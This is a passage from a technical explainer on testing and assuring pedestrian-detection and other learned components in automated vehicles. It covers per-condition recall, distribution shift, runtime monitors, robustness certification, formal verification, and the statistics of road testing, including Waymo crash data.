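If the contract demands an average of 95%, the same detector passes the test and fails on the road. It misses 36 of every 1,000 pedestrians in the test, and the average also hides that 20 of those 36 are on rainy nights. Requiring 95% in every condition would have exposed the problem before release, however common each condition was.

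Measurements on real images show the same pattern. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a modern object detector on the validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes labelled by weather and time of day. The detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549 across all conditions, a recall of 65%, which was also its recall on clear days. Recall was 58% on rainy nights, and in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people.

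Twenty-two cases give only a rough estimate. A conventional 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 10% to 43%, and even that treats the 22 people as independent cases, which people in the same picture are not. Herd and colleagues deal with scarce data by adding two imaginary cases to each condition, one success and one failure. The estimate for fog becomes (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25%, with an uncertainty of 2 / 24, or 0.083. For clear days, with 4,242 cases, the uncertainty is only 0.0005. Engineers can use the uncertainty to distinguish a condition in which the detector is known to be weak from one that needs more data. When data are extremely scarce, the method is less cautious than it looks. The only truck in fog at night was missed, yet the formula gives an estimated recall of 33%.

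As the number of conditions grows, fewer cases fall under each one. Ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million combinations. Kuwajima and colleagues point to projection coverage, which requires test data to cover all combinations of a few attributes at a time. For pairs, the ten attributes give only 1,125 combinations of values, and each image covers 45 of them. Testing only pairs assumes that failures rarely depend on a combination of three or more attributes.

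Risk is another sensible basis for the proportions, besides exposure. Salay and Czarnecki want riskier inputs to have more weight in the data, so that the error rate is lowest where errors do the most harm. For a list of possible hazards, Kuwajima and colleagues suggest CV-HAZOP, in which engineers catalogued by hand 1,469 things that can go wrong in computer vision.

### When the road stops resembling the test

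The change from 96.4% to 90.7% is an example of shift, a difference between the data used for testing and the data the component receives in operation. Kuwajima and colleagues expect shift to grow over time, and want developers to keep updating the model or at least detect the difference. Both require a record of what the test data were supposed to represent, so that developers can compare the operational data with it.

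If cars log the weather and the time of day, engineers can combine the new proportions with the per-condition results in the table to predict the new average without labelling new images. The calculation fails if something changes within a condition. Heavier rain or more people wearing dark coats could lower the recall for rainy nights from 80% to 70%, and engineers would see nothing unusual in the log. They would need new labelled images to measure the drop.

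Cases can also be logged under the wrong condition. Herd and colleagues simulated this by moving results from clear days into the record for fog, and found that even small amounts had a visible effect. By their formula, if 1% of the clear-day cases, about 42 people, end up under fog, the estimated recall in fog rises from 25% to 51%. The stated uncertainty also falls from 0.083 to 0.03, so the figure for fog would look both better and more certain than it should. Herd and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between conditions and do not lead to overconfidence.

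### Requirements borrowed from human sight

Fog and darkness vary in severity, so a requirement also has to say how much of a disturbance the component must tolerate. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) contrasts robustness to small changes in the input, which has a natural mathematical definition, with "detect everything that matters for controlling the car, and nothing else", which does not. But the mathematical definition does not specify how large a change the component must tolerate. Hu and colleagues propose basing this limit on human decisions, so that if a change in an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the component's either.

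One group of researchers measures a change to an image by how much visual information is lost, on a scale from 0 (no visible harm) to 1. To find out how much loss people tolerate, they recruited about 2,000 participants online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second and asked whether it contained a car. They altered the images in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and electronic noise, and looked for the point at which human performance fell significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to 0.84 on the scale.

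That limit on image changes is used in two kinds of requirement. The first requires the component to be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit as on the originals. The second requires it to give the same answers on both, right or wrong, so testers don't need labels. Because the first kind only compares accuracy before and after the change, a classifier that gets one image in three right both times satisfies it, as a small example from Hu and colleagues shows. A safety engineer would have to add a minimum accuracy.

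None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result mixes serious failures with trivial ones. One model fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed, while ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise. Given the spread in its results, ResNet50 would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass. That would put it above 100%, so the test could not have shown that it met the requirement.

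The limits also depend on the images. On a second set, with much lower resolution, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and its own camera. Human sight is also a poor standard where people see badly. If drivers fail to notice someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, a requirement based on human sight won't make the detector notice that person either, although automatic braking would be most useful there.

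### Revising the domain after failures

Nobody can list all the relevant conditions in advance, so engineers have to revise the list as failures occur. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, includes refining the input space among the steps for deriving safety requirements. Engineers can do this by splitting a broad condition such as "night" into narrower ones such as lit streets and unlit roads, each with its own data and required performance. The document also covers requirements for data sets and measures during operation. Each project has to argue for its own detailed requirements because, according to the document's introduction, applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast for it to provide ones that would guarantee acceptable risk.

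Bennaceur and colleagues offer a procedure for such revisions. It starts with a diagram that breaks a goal, such as safe crossing for pedestrians, into narrower goals and the assumptions they depend on, such as the pedestrian being visible. A search program then generates simulated traffic scenes, favouring those in which the car violates a requirement. Engineers discard the scenes that fall outside the declared domain and group the rest into *obstacles*, conditions that prevent a goal from being met. Finally, they decide whether to change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements.

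In a test of this approach on a braking system, a pedestrian detector trained on everyday photographs consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. It also had trouble with fog and occasionally with bright clothing. These obstacles call for different decisions. A child is a pedestrian whom the system must protect, so the engineers have to repair S. Fog contradicts the assumption of visibility, so they can either repair S or exclude fog from D.

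| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distances persisted |
| Retraining with 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; braking in moderate fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs), without retraining |
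| Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence | No separate measurement |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the larger model's longer computing time. But the difference was 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 16 metres per second travels less than 3 centimetres, so something else probably contributed. The study also used few runs, and two collisions in 25 are compatible with a true rate of about one in four. As the authors acknowledge, it had no comparison group using another procedure and involved no outside engineers. The study shows that the procedure can lead from a failure to a missing assumption, but the improvements came from retraining and cautious braking, which a team could have tried without a diagram.

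A team can also abuse this procedure by declaring every awkward failure outside the domain, which restores D, S ⊨ R only on paper. Bennaceur and colleagues kept moderate fog inside the domain because cars could plausibly encounter it, and excluded extreme fog. A team under pressure to release a product might exclude moderate fog too, so somebody without a stake in the release date should review each exclusion.

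### Checking preconditions while driving

Once D is written down, a car can check parts of it on the road using a runtime monitor, a separate check on whether the component can currently be relied on. Salay and Czarnecki argue that if a precondition fails, the system should stop trusting the output and move to a safe state. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the component itself to report "unknown" in such cases, so that the planning software does not mistake a guess for a fact.

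The simplest monitors check a condition directly. A rain sensor, a clock, a map and the speedometer can check many of the conditions that define the car's declared domain, and they don't depend on the detector's training data. But they can only check conditions that somebody thought to declare and that a sensor can measure. Poor visibility is hard to check because the best instrument for measuring it is often the camera that itself needs checking. US regulators have investigated how well Tesla's software detects poor visibility.

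Other monitors detect inputs unlike the training data, which may catch conditions that nobody declared. SMIRK's anomaly detector does this by trying to reconstruct the image. Kuwajima and colleagues describe a monitor that uses the network's internal activity instead. After training, developers record which patterns of units become active on familiar data, and during operation the monitor measures how far the current pattern differs from them.

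A third approach uses the component's own uncertainty. Salay and Czarnecki suggest falling back on a cruder rule when confidence is low, such as treating any object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. Applying that rule all the time would be intolerable, but it is acceptable in the few doubtful cases. The cautious braking in the simulator study works on the same principle. The weakness of this approach is that a detector can be confidently wrong. If it misses a person entirely, it draws no box, so there is no low confidence score to trigger a response.

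A monitor can miss a violated precondition or raise a false alarm when the component is working well. In SMIRK's final test, the anomaly detector let no geometric shape through but rejected about 3% of the pedestrians within 50 metres, and most of these wrong rejections involved the construction worker. The monitor had learned from the same three pedestrian figures as the detector, so it relied on the same unstated assumption about what pedestrians look like. Rejecting the shapes was also relatively easy, because cones and boxes look less like people than most things a car meets on a road do.

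A monitor with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 violates a precondition, and the monitor catches 95% of violations but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 and raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. At ten images per second, the car would have a false alarm about every ten seconds. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but that leaves less time for braking.

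The system's response to an alarm matters as much as the error rates. SMIRK responds by not braking, which suits a car with an attentive driver, who can still brake but can hardly counteract ghost braking. In a car without a driver, nobody would then brake for the construction worker.

### Specifications drafted by language models

Much of the work described so far involves making vague requirements precise, and two recent proposals would use language models for part of it. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, use the example of an experimental NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. Because the English requirement is ambiguous, a language model produces several candidate versions in a restricted form of English that allows each only one reading. A formal tool then finds where the candidates differ and shows an engineer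 the differences as concrete scenarios, which the engineer accepts or rejects until one candidate remains. Other tools translate the remaining candidate into logic, check for conflicts with other requirements and generate tests.

It is sensible to have the language model list possible meanings, which it does quickly, and the engineer decide which one is intended. The paper presents this as a research idea and reports no error rates, so it is unclear how often the list omits the intended meaning.

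Zheng and colleagues give language models a similar role. The models can extract requirements from documents, propose the conditions under which a component should work and point out missing assumptions, but they should not approve their own drafts. Other tools and people have to check that each draft is well formed and internally consistent, that every requirement in it traces back to a system requirement, and that it agrees with how the system actually behaves.

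Neither proposal removes the grounding problem. In the rover example, the final formula contains the condition that the rover has encountered a cone, and software has to determine from camera images whether that is true. Mavridou and colleagues use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and count the condition as true when the score exceeds 0.4. The formula is exact, but evaluating it depends on another learned component, which needs its own preconditions.

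## How much does observation noise degrade a learned component, and how is that measured?

The accuracy of pedestrian-detection software depends partly on how clean its input images are. Engineers measure the degradation from observation noise differently depending on whether they are concerned about natural causes, such as weather, or deliberate attacks.

Natural disturbance comes from the surroundings or the equipment. Fog reduces contrast, low sun causes glare, movement blurs the picture, and a loose connector drops part of the data. In medicine, a scanner from a different manufacturer can show the same tissue with different contrast. The useful measure is the component's error rate under the disturbances it will meet. With worst-case disturbance, a person or a search program chooses the change to cause an error, and the tester checks whether any such change exists. If a detector is wrong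 on one in a million randomly speckled copies of an image, its error rate under natural speckle is negligible, but an attacker who finds such a copy can defeat it.

Natural changes in data seem to trouble working engineers more than adversarial attacks do. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners for their five main problems with models in production. Seventeen chose data unlike the training data, and nine chose adversarial attacks.

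Worst-case disturbance is easier to define exactly. A component f is *locally robust* at an input x if its output stays the same for every input within a distance ε:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

EASA's stability formula resembles this one but requires only a similar output, not an identical decision. Here ε limits the change in the input, which can be measured in several ways. Under the maximum norm, every colour value in the image may change by up to ε, so ε = 2/255 lets each value move by two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change in a few pixels can count the same as a tiny change in many. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest scoring robustness by the largest distance at which the model still answers correctly. The score for one image does not apply to others.

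### Simulated weather

The simplest test for natural disturbance corrupts labeled images with increasing severity and records how far the model's score falls. ImageNet-C established this method for image classifiers in 2019, and the Robust Detection Benchmark did the same for object detectors that year.

Researchers now apply similar tests to vision-language models, which are large models trained on both images and text. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies four corruptions. Glare is a bright spot with a radius of 150 to 300 pixels, motion blur averages 15 to 34 neighbouring pixels along each row, and lens occlusion blurs two to four elliptical patches. Fog follows the formula

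I′ = (1 − α) · I + α · 255 · M

where I is the original pixel value, M is a haze mask between 0 and 1, and α is the opacity, between 0.4 and 0.8. Take the thinnest haze, α = 0.4, at a point where the mask is 0.5. A dark coat with a value of 40 becomes 0.6 × 40 + 51 = 75, and the pale road behind it goes from 160 to 147. The contrast between them shrinks from 120 levels to 72. The formula ignores distance, although real fog hides a pedestrian at 60 metres far more than one at 10.

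*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) also corrupts data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and grades each disturbance as easy, medium or hard. The fog parameter for lidar takes the values 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these are rates of light loss per metre, they correspond to a visibility of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. An image-editing library generates the camera fog at severities 1, 3 and 5, which have no physical unit. An engineer whose system must work in fog with visibility down to 150 metres could therefore choose the matching lidar test but not the matching camera test. It is also unclear whether "medium" describes the same fog for both sensors, which matters for a car that combines them.

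### Real weather

Testing on photographs taken in bad weather avoids the question of whether simulated conditions are realistic. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them without further training on ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a fast design that processes an image in one pass. The others were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses the transformer design common in language models.

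The table shows recall and precision (the share of reported detections that are correct) for pedestrians. The last column gives the fall in average precision, a score that combines the two across all confidence cut-offs.

| Condition | Pedestrians in test | YOLO11m recall | YOLO11m precision | Faster R-CNN recall | Faster R-CNN precision | Fall in score, all five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
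| Clear day | 4,242 | 55% | 75% | 59% | 35% | – |
| Fog | 238 | 45% | 72% | 53% | 33% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 778 | 47% | 81% | 56% | 32% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 42% | 72% | 48% | 28% | 21–27% |
| Night | 829 | 36% | 74% | 39% | 31% | 35–49% |

YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather, detected 55% of pedestrians by day and 36% at night, while its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) hardly changed. For a braking system like SMIRK, that would mean more missed pedestrians at night but little change in the share of detections that could cause ghost braking.

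Averaging over all object types hides much of this degradation. YOLO11m's average score was slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), and Mahin and colleagues list its fog drop as 0% because they count improvements as zero. Its pedestrian score fell by 10%, but higher scores for trucks and buses offset this, though the fog images contained only 23 buses.

Ranking detectors by relative drop can also favour the wrong one. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score, the largest share of the five detectors, so it ranks as the most robust. But YOLO11m had a higher pedestrian score than Faster R-CNN in every condition, including at night (0.42 against 0.31).

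Weather explains only part of the drop, because the two collections also differ in their cameras and streets. The training images contained no bad weather, and few carmakers would train that way for a car that has to drive at night. The figures show roughly what happens when a team leaves a condition out of its training data, and they probably overstate the loss for a team that includes it. They also apply only to cameras. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less, but fog and rain scatter its pulses.

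Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence matched how often they were right. For YOLO11m, the average gap between the two was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so its confidence was no less accurate in the dark. But the calculation covers only the boxes a detector draws, so it leaves out the 64% of pedestrians YOLO11m missed at night.

### Why one score is not enough

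Mahin and colleagues trained each detector with one fixed random seed, which makes the experiment repeatable but does not measure how much the results would vary between seeds. At night, the pedestrian score fell by 34.6% for YOLO11m and 35.2% for YOLOv8m, and one run of each is not enough to tell whether that difference would persist after retraining. The choice of test images adds further uncertainty. With 829 pedestrians, a recall of 36% has a margin of about three percentage points either way, even if every pedestrian counts as an independent case.

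Input noise adds a third kind of variation, which remains when the model and the images stay the same. Kuwajima and colleagues want quality measures to record this variation.

Suppose testers run the detector with the 18 agreed functions five times, with fresh noise each time, and calculate X = 1 − A/B for each trial:

| Trial | Incorrect functions (A) | Correctness (X) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.83 |
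| 2 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.67 |

The mean is 0.77, the variance is 0.005, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.07. If the contract requires 0.75, the detector passes on average but fails in two of the five trials. A team that ran only one trial could have honestly reported anything from 0.67 to 0.83. The contract therefore has to state the kind and amount of noise, the number of trials, and whether the mean or a given share of the trials must pass. More trials make the estimate of the mean more certain, but they don't reduce the spread, so the detector's performance will still vary in the car.

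### Randomised smoothing

Repeated noisy trials can also support a worst-case guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wrap a classifier in a vote. The wrapper makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change to the original image can alter the result of the vote as long as its Euclidean size is below

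R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula applies to any classifier, however large, because the proof uses only the two probabilities. With two classes and a given pA, a change of size d most reduces the probability of the original answer when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. In that worst case, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and the vote does not change as long as this value stays above one half.

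With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two converted values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16. As a check, a change of size 1 lowers the worst classifier's probability to 63%, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the wrapper estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. If 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, pA is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. At ten camera images per second, that means about 3,000 runs of the network every second. Larger guarantees soon require far more runs. At the same σ and confidence, increasing the number of unanimous copies from 100 to 100,000 raises the radius only from 0.94 to 2.0.

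A radius of 1.16 is tiny compared with the change fog makes to an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, a change spread evenly across the image stays within the radius only if each value moves by no more than 0.003, which is less than one level out of 255. The thin haze in the earlier example raised the dark coat by 35 levels. A change of that size stays within the radius only if it affects no more than 71 values, or roughly 24 pixels. Across the whole image, it amounts to a distance of 53, about 46 times the radius.

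A much larger radius would not help. Painting over a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high, changing every value by 100 levels, moves the image a distance of only 21. A detector that gave the same answer everywhere within a distance of 53 would therefore have to ignore whether the pedestrian was there. The guarantee covers only small changes, though in every direction, so it does not cover the large changes that fog makes in a few particular directions.

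### Formal verification

A formal verifier tries to prove that a network has a required property for every input in a permitted set, rather than testing a sample of those inputs. It proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The leading tools calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem when the bounds are too loose.

For example, suppose a network takes an input x between 0.4 and 0.6 and has two units that compute a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 0.5 − x). Its confidence is 1 − a − b. Each unit lies between 0 and 0.1, so the confidence is at least 0.8, but this bound is too low to prove that the confidence meets a cut-off of 0.85. The verifier then considers x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 separately. In each half one of the units is zero, so the confidence is at least 0.9 and the proof succeeds. Every unit that might be either on or off can require another split,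 so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what current tools can do. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted by counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
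| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for everyday photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to whether tools can verify it. VGG-16 has about 18 times as many parameters as SMIRK's detector, and the tool proved all 18 of its properties, which covered disturbances from a single pixel to the whole image. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller, but no tool proved robustness on any of the 45 problems. This was mostly because the networks were not robust, as the winning tool found counterexamples for 36 of the problems. Two of the three networks recognise more than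 95% of German signs in ordinary tests, so high accuracy had not made them locally robust.

The competition offers only a rough comparison for pedestrian detection, because its YOLO problems use a simplified detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels, in which a distant pedestrian would occupy very few pixels. The tools can also give wrong answers. The winner gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none; its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. An engineer who uses a proof from one of these tools in an assurance argument also needs evidence that the tool is sound.

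Most of these image problems measure disturbance by pixel distance, so they share the weakness of the smoothing radius. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), instead describes the disturbance as a movement of the camera. The method calculates how each pixel changes as the camera shifts or turns, encloses the resulting curve between straight lines, and passes those lines to a verifier.

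The team applied the method to a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. The network does not necessarily fail on the uncertified images, because the straight lines also enclose some images that no camera movement would produce. Still, these figures are hardly evidence that the network is robust.

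The method assumes a flat scene, such as a runway or a traffic sign. Pedestrians are not flat, so for a pedestrian detector the method would cover only rotations about the camera's centre, such as the camera tilting when a car hits a bump. Durand and colleagues consider lens flare and snow more complex than camera movement, and their formulas cover neither.

### Remedies and their costs

Augmentation, adding disturbed copies of images to the training data, is the most direct remedy, but it may help only with the disturbances the team thought of. Durand and colleagues tested a classifier for small photographs against camera rotations of up to five degrees. They certified 69% of the images when the camera rolled, which rotates the picture, but only 7% when it turned sideways, which changes the perspective. They attribute the difference partly to the common use of rotated pictures in training.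 The two movements also differ in difficulty, so augmentation accounts for only part of the gap.

Making a classifier more tolerant of noise usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. In the 2019 smoothing experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. At σ = 0.5, the classifier was correct and certified against changes of size 1 on 37% of the images.

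Newer training methods that aim at provable robustness face the same trade-off. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Tolerated change per colour value | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Correct and proved robust | Verification timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 levels | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
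| 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 levels | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Raising the tolerance from two levels to eight lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points, and eight levels is far less than the 35 by which thin haze brightened the coat. The wider network is more accurate at two levels but has a lower proved score, partly because the verifier timed out more often, so the proved score depends on the verifier as well as the network. For a braking system whose main problem is weather, protection against such small changes would not justify losing this much accuracy.

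Sensor fusion leaves the detector unchanged and adds another kind of sensor that fails under different conditions. Its effect depends on how the system combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera misses 64% of pedestrians at night, as YOLO11m did, a radar misses 10%, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a person, it misses only 6.4% of pedestrians but brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. If it brakes only when both detect one, it has fewer false alarms but misses 68%. SMIRK works in this second way, because it uses the camera only after the radar has detected an object. Independence is doubtful in bad weather, since heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar together.

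Combining successive images is cheaper than adding hardware. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 36% of images and its misses are independent, it misses her in all ten images about 1% of the time. Ten images take about a second to capture, during which a car at 16 metres per second travels 16 metres, so some of the extra detections come too late for the car to brake in time.

But misses are seldom independent, because fog, darkness and a drop on the lens persist from one image to the next, while random speckle changes. A detector might never find the 30% of pedestrians who wear dark clothes and find the others in 51% of images. Its single-image recall is again 36%, but after ten images it still overlooks 30% of pedestrians, not the 1% expected if misses were independent. Repeated trials reveal the difference only if testers record the results for each pedestrian. Low variance in the total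 score can be misleading, because a detector that misses the same people every time scores very consistently.

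## Why do rare cases limit what testing can show?

Testers can't test a rare case until they find an example of it, whereas they can add noise to any image they already have. A detector that overlooks people in wheelchairs will pass every test that includes no wheelchairs. A long run without failures gives some reassurance, and testers can use statistics to calculate how long the run must be.

### How long a clean record has to be

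Suppose a component fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If the component really is as bad as p, a clean record should be unlikely. Testers who accept a chance α of being fooled therefore need e^(−pn) ≤ α, or

n ≥ −ln(α) / p

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p independent trials without a failure, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Successive images of one pedestrian hardly count as separate encounters, because misses in them are seldom independent.

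*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover. The requirement rises to 422 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes accepts for components. It also depends on the death rate used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to 224 million miles.

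These distances assume a perfect record. At the 2013 death rate, a fleet with one death needs 435 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two needs 578 million. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the fleet is as safe as human drivers. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, according to the RAND results summarized in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019).

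Large improvements are much easier to show. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with at most two deaths, few enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. Proving that a fleet meets a very strict target is harder, because the distance required grows in proportion to the strictness. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates 30 billion miles for a target 1,000 times safer than human driving. A car exactly on target would average one fatal accident over that distance, so showing with 95% confidence that the target is met would take three times as many miles.

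One reply to these figures is that engineers already know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with the confidence engineers can justify before testing and assumes the worst about everything else. In the paper's example, this reduces the death-free miles required from 275 million to 69 million.

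A simplified calculation gives the same figure. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the car's death rate is negligible, and assume the worst for the other 10%, a rate p just above the human one. The odds that the rate is negligible are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^(pn), so pn has to reach ln(19/9) = 0.75, which takes 69 million miles. The saving comes entirely from the initial 90%, and a team whose detector has no full specification would have trouble justifying that number. Once people have died, the method also requires far more driving than less cautious Bayesian methods, with 10 to 20 times as many miles for a fleet that has had 43 deaths.

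### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from the roughly 220 million that Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. At that pace of about 50 million miles every three months, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody would collect this much evidence before release. Waymo collected it on public streets, mostly while running a taxi service.

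The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences it published. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to find which true rates are compatible with a count, and treat the human figure as known.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
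|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash injuring a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Even the lower ends of these intervals are large reductions. The evidence from single cities is weaker. In Atlanta, the reduction in serious crashes is 100%, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

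In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also reports a reduction in crashes, based on an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers overall. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

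Comparisons between a fleet's crash rate and that of human drivers are easy to get wrong. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Comparing the fleet's rate with 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

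Empty cars cause an error in the other direction. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes in federal files. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those involving automated cars injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied automated cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't fully explain Waymo's results, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and an empty car can still injure a pedestrian.

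There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have no deaths 5% of the time and at most one 21% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, its mileage is too low for a statistically significant result. The figure for serious injuries includes deaths, but it is based on three crashes, and Waymo leaves out a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

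A low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely but doesn't guarantee it. A fleet might avoid the ordinary collisions that injure people and still have a rare failure that kills several at once. In January, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued that the safety question was unsettled. The evidence now indicates that Waymo's robotaxis have a lower injury rate than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it is still unclear whether their death rate is lower.

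### Why fixing each discovered case may not help much

When a test drive exposes a failure, engineers usually fix it and continue testing. How much the fix helps depends on how failures are spread across different kinds of cases.

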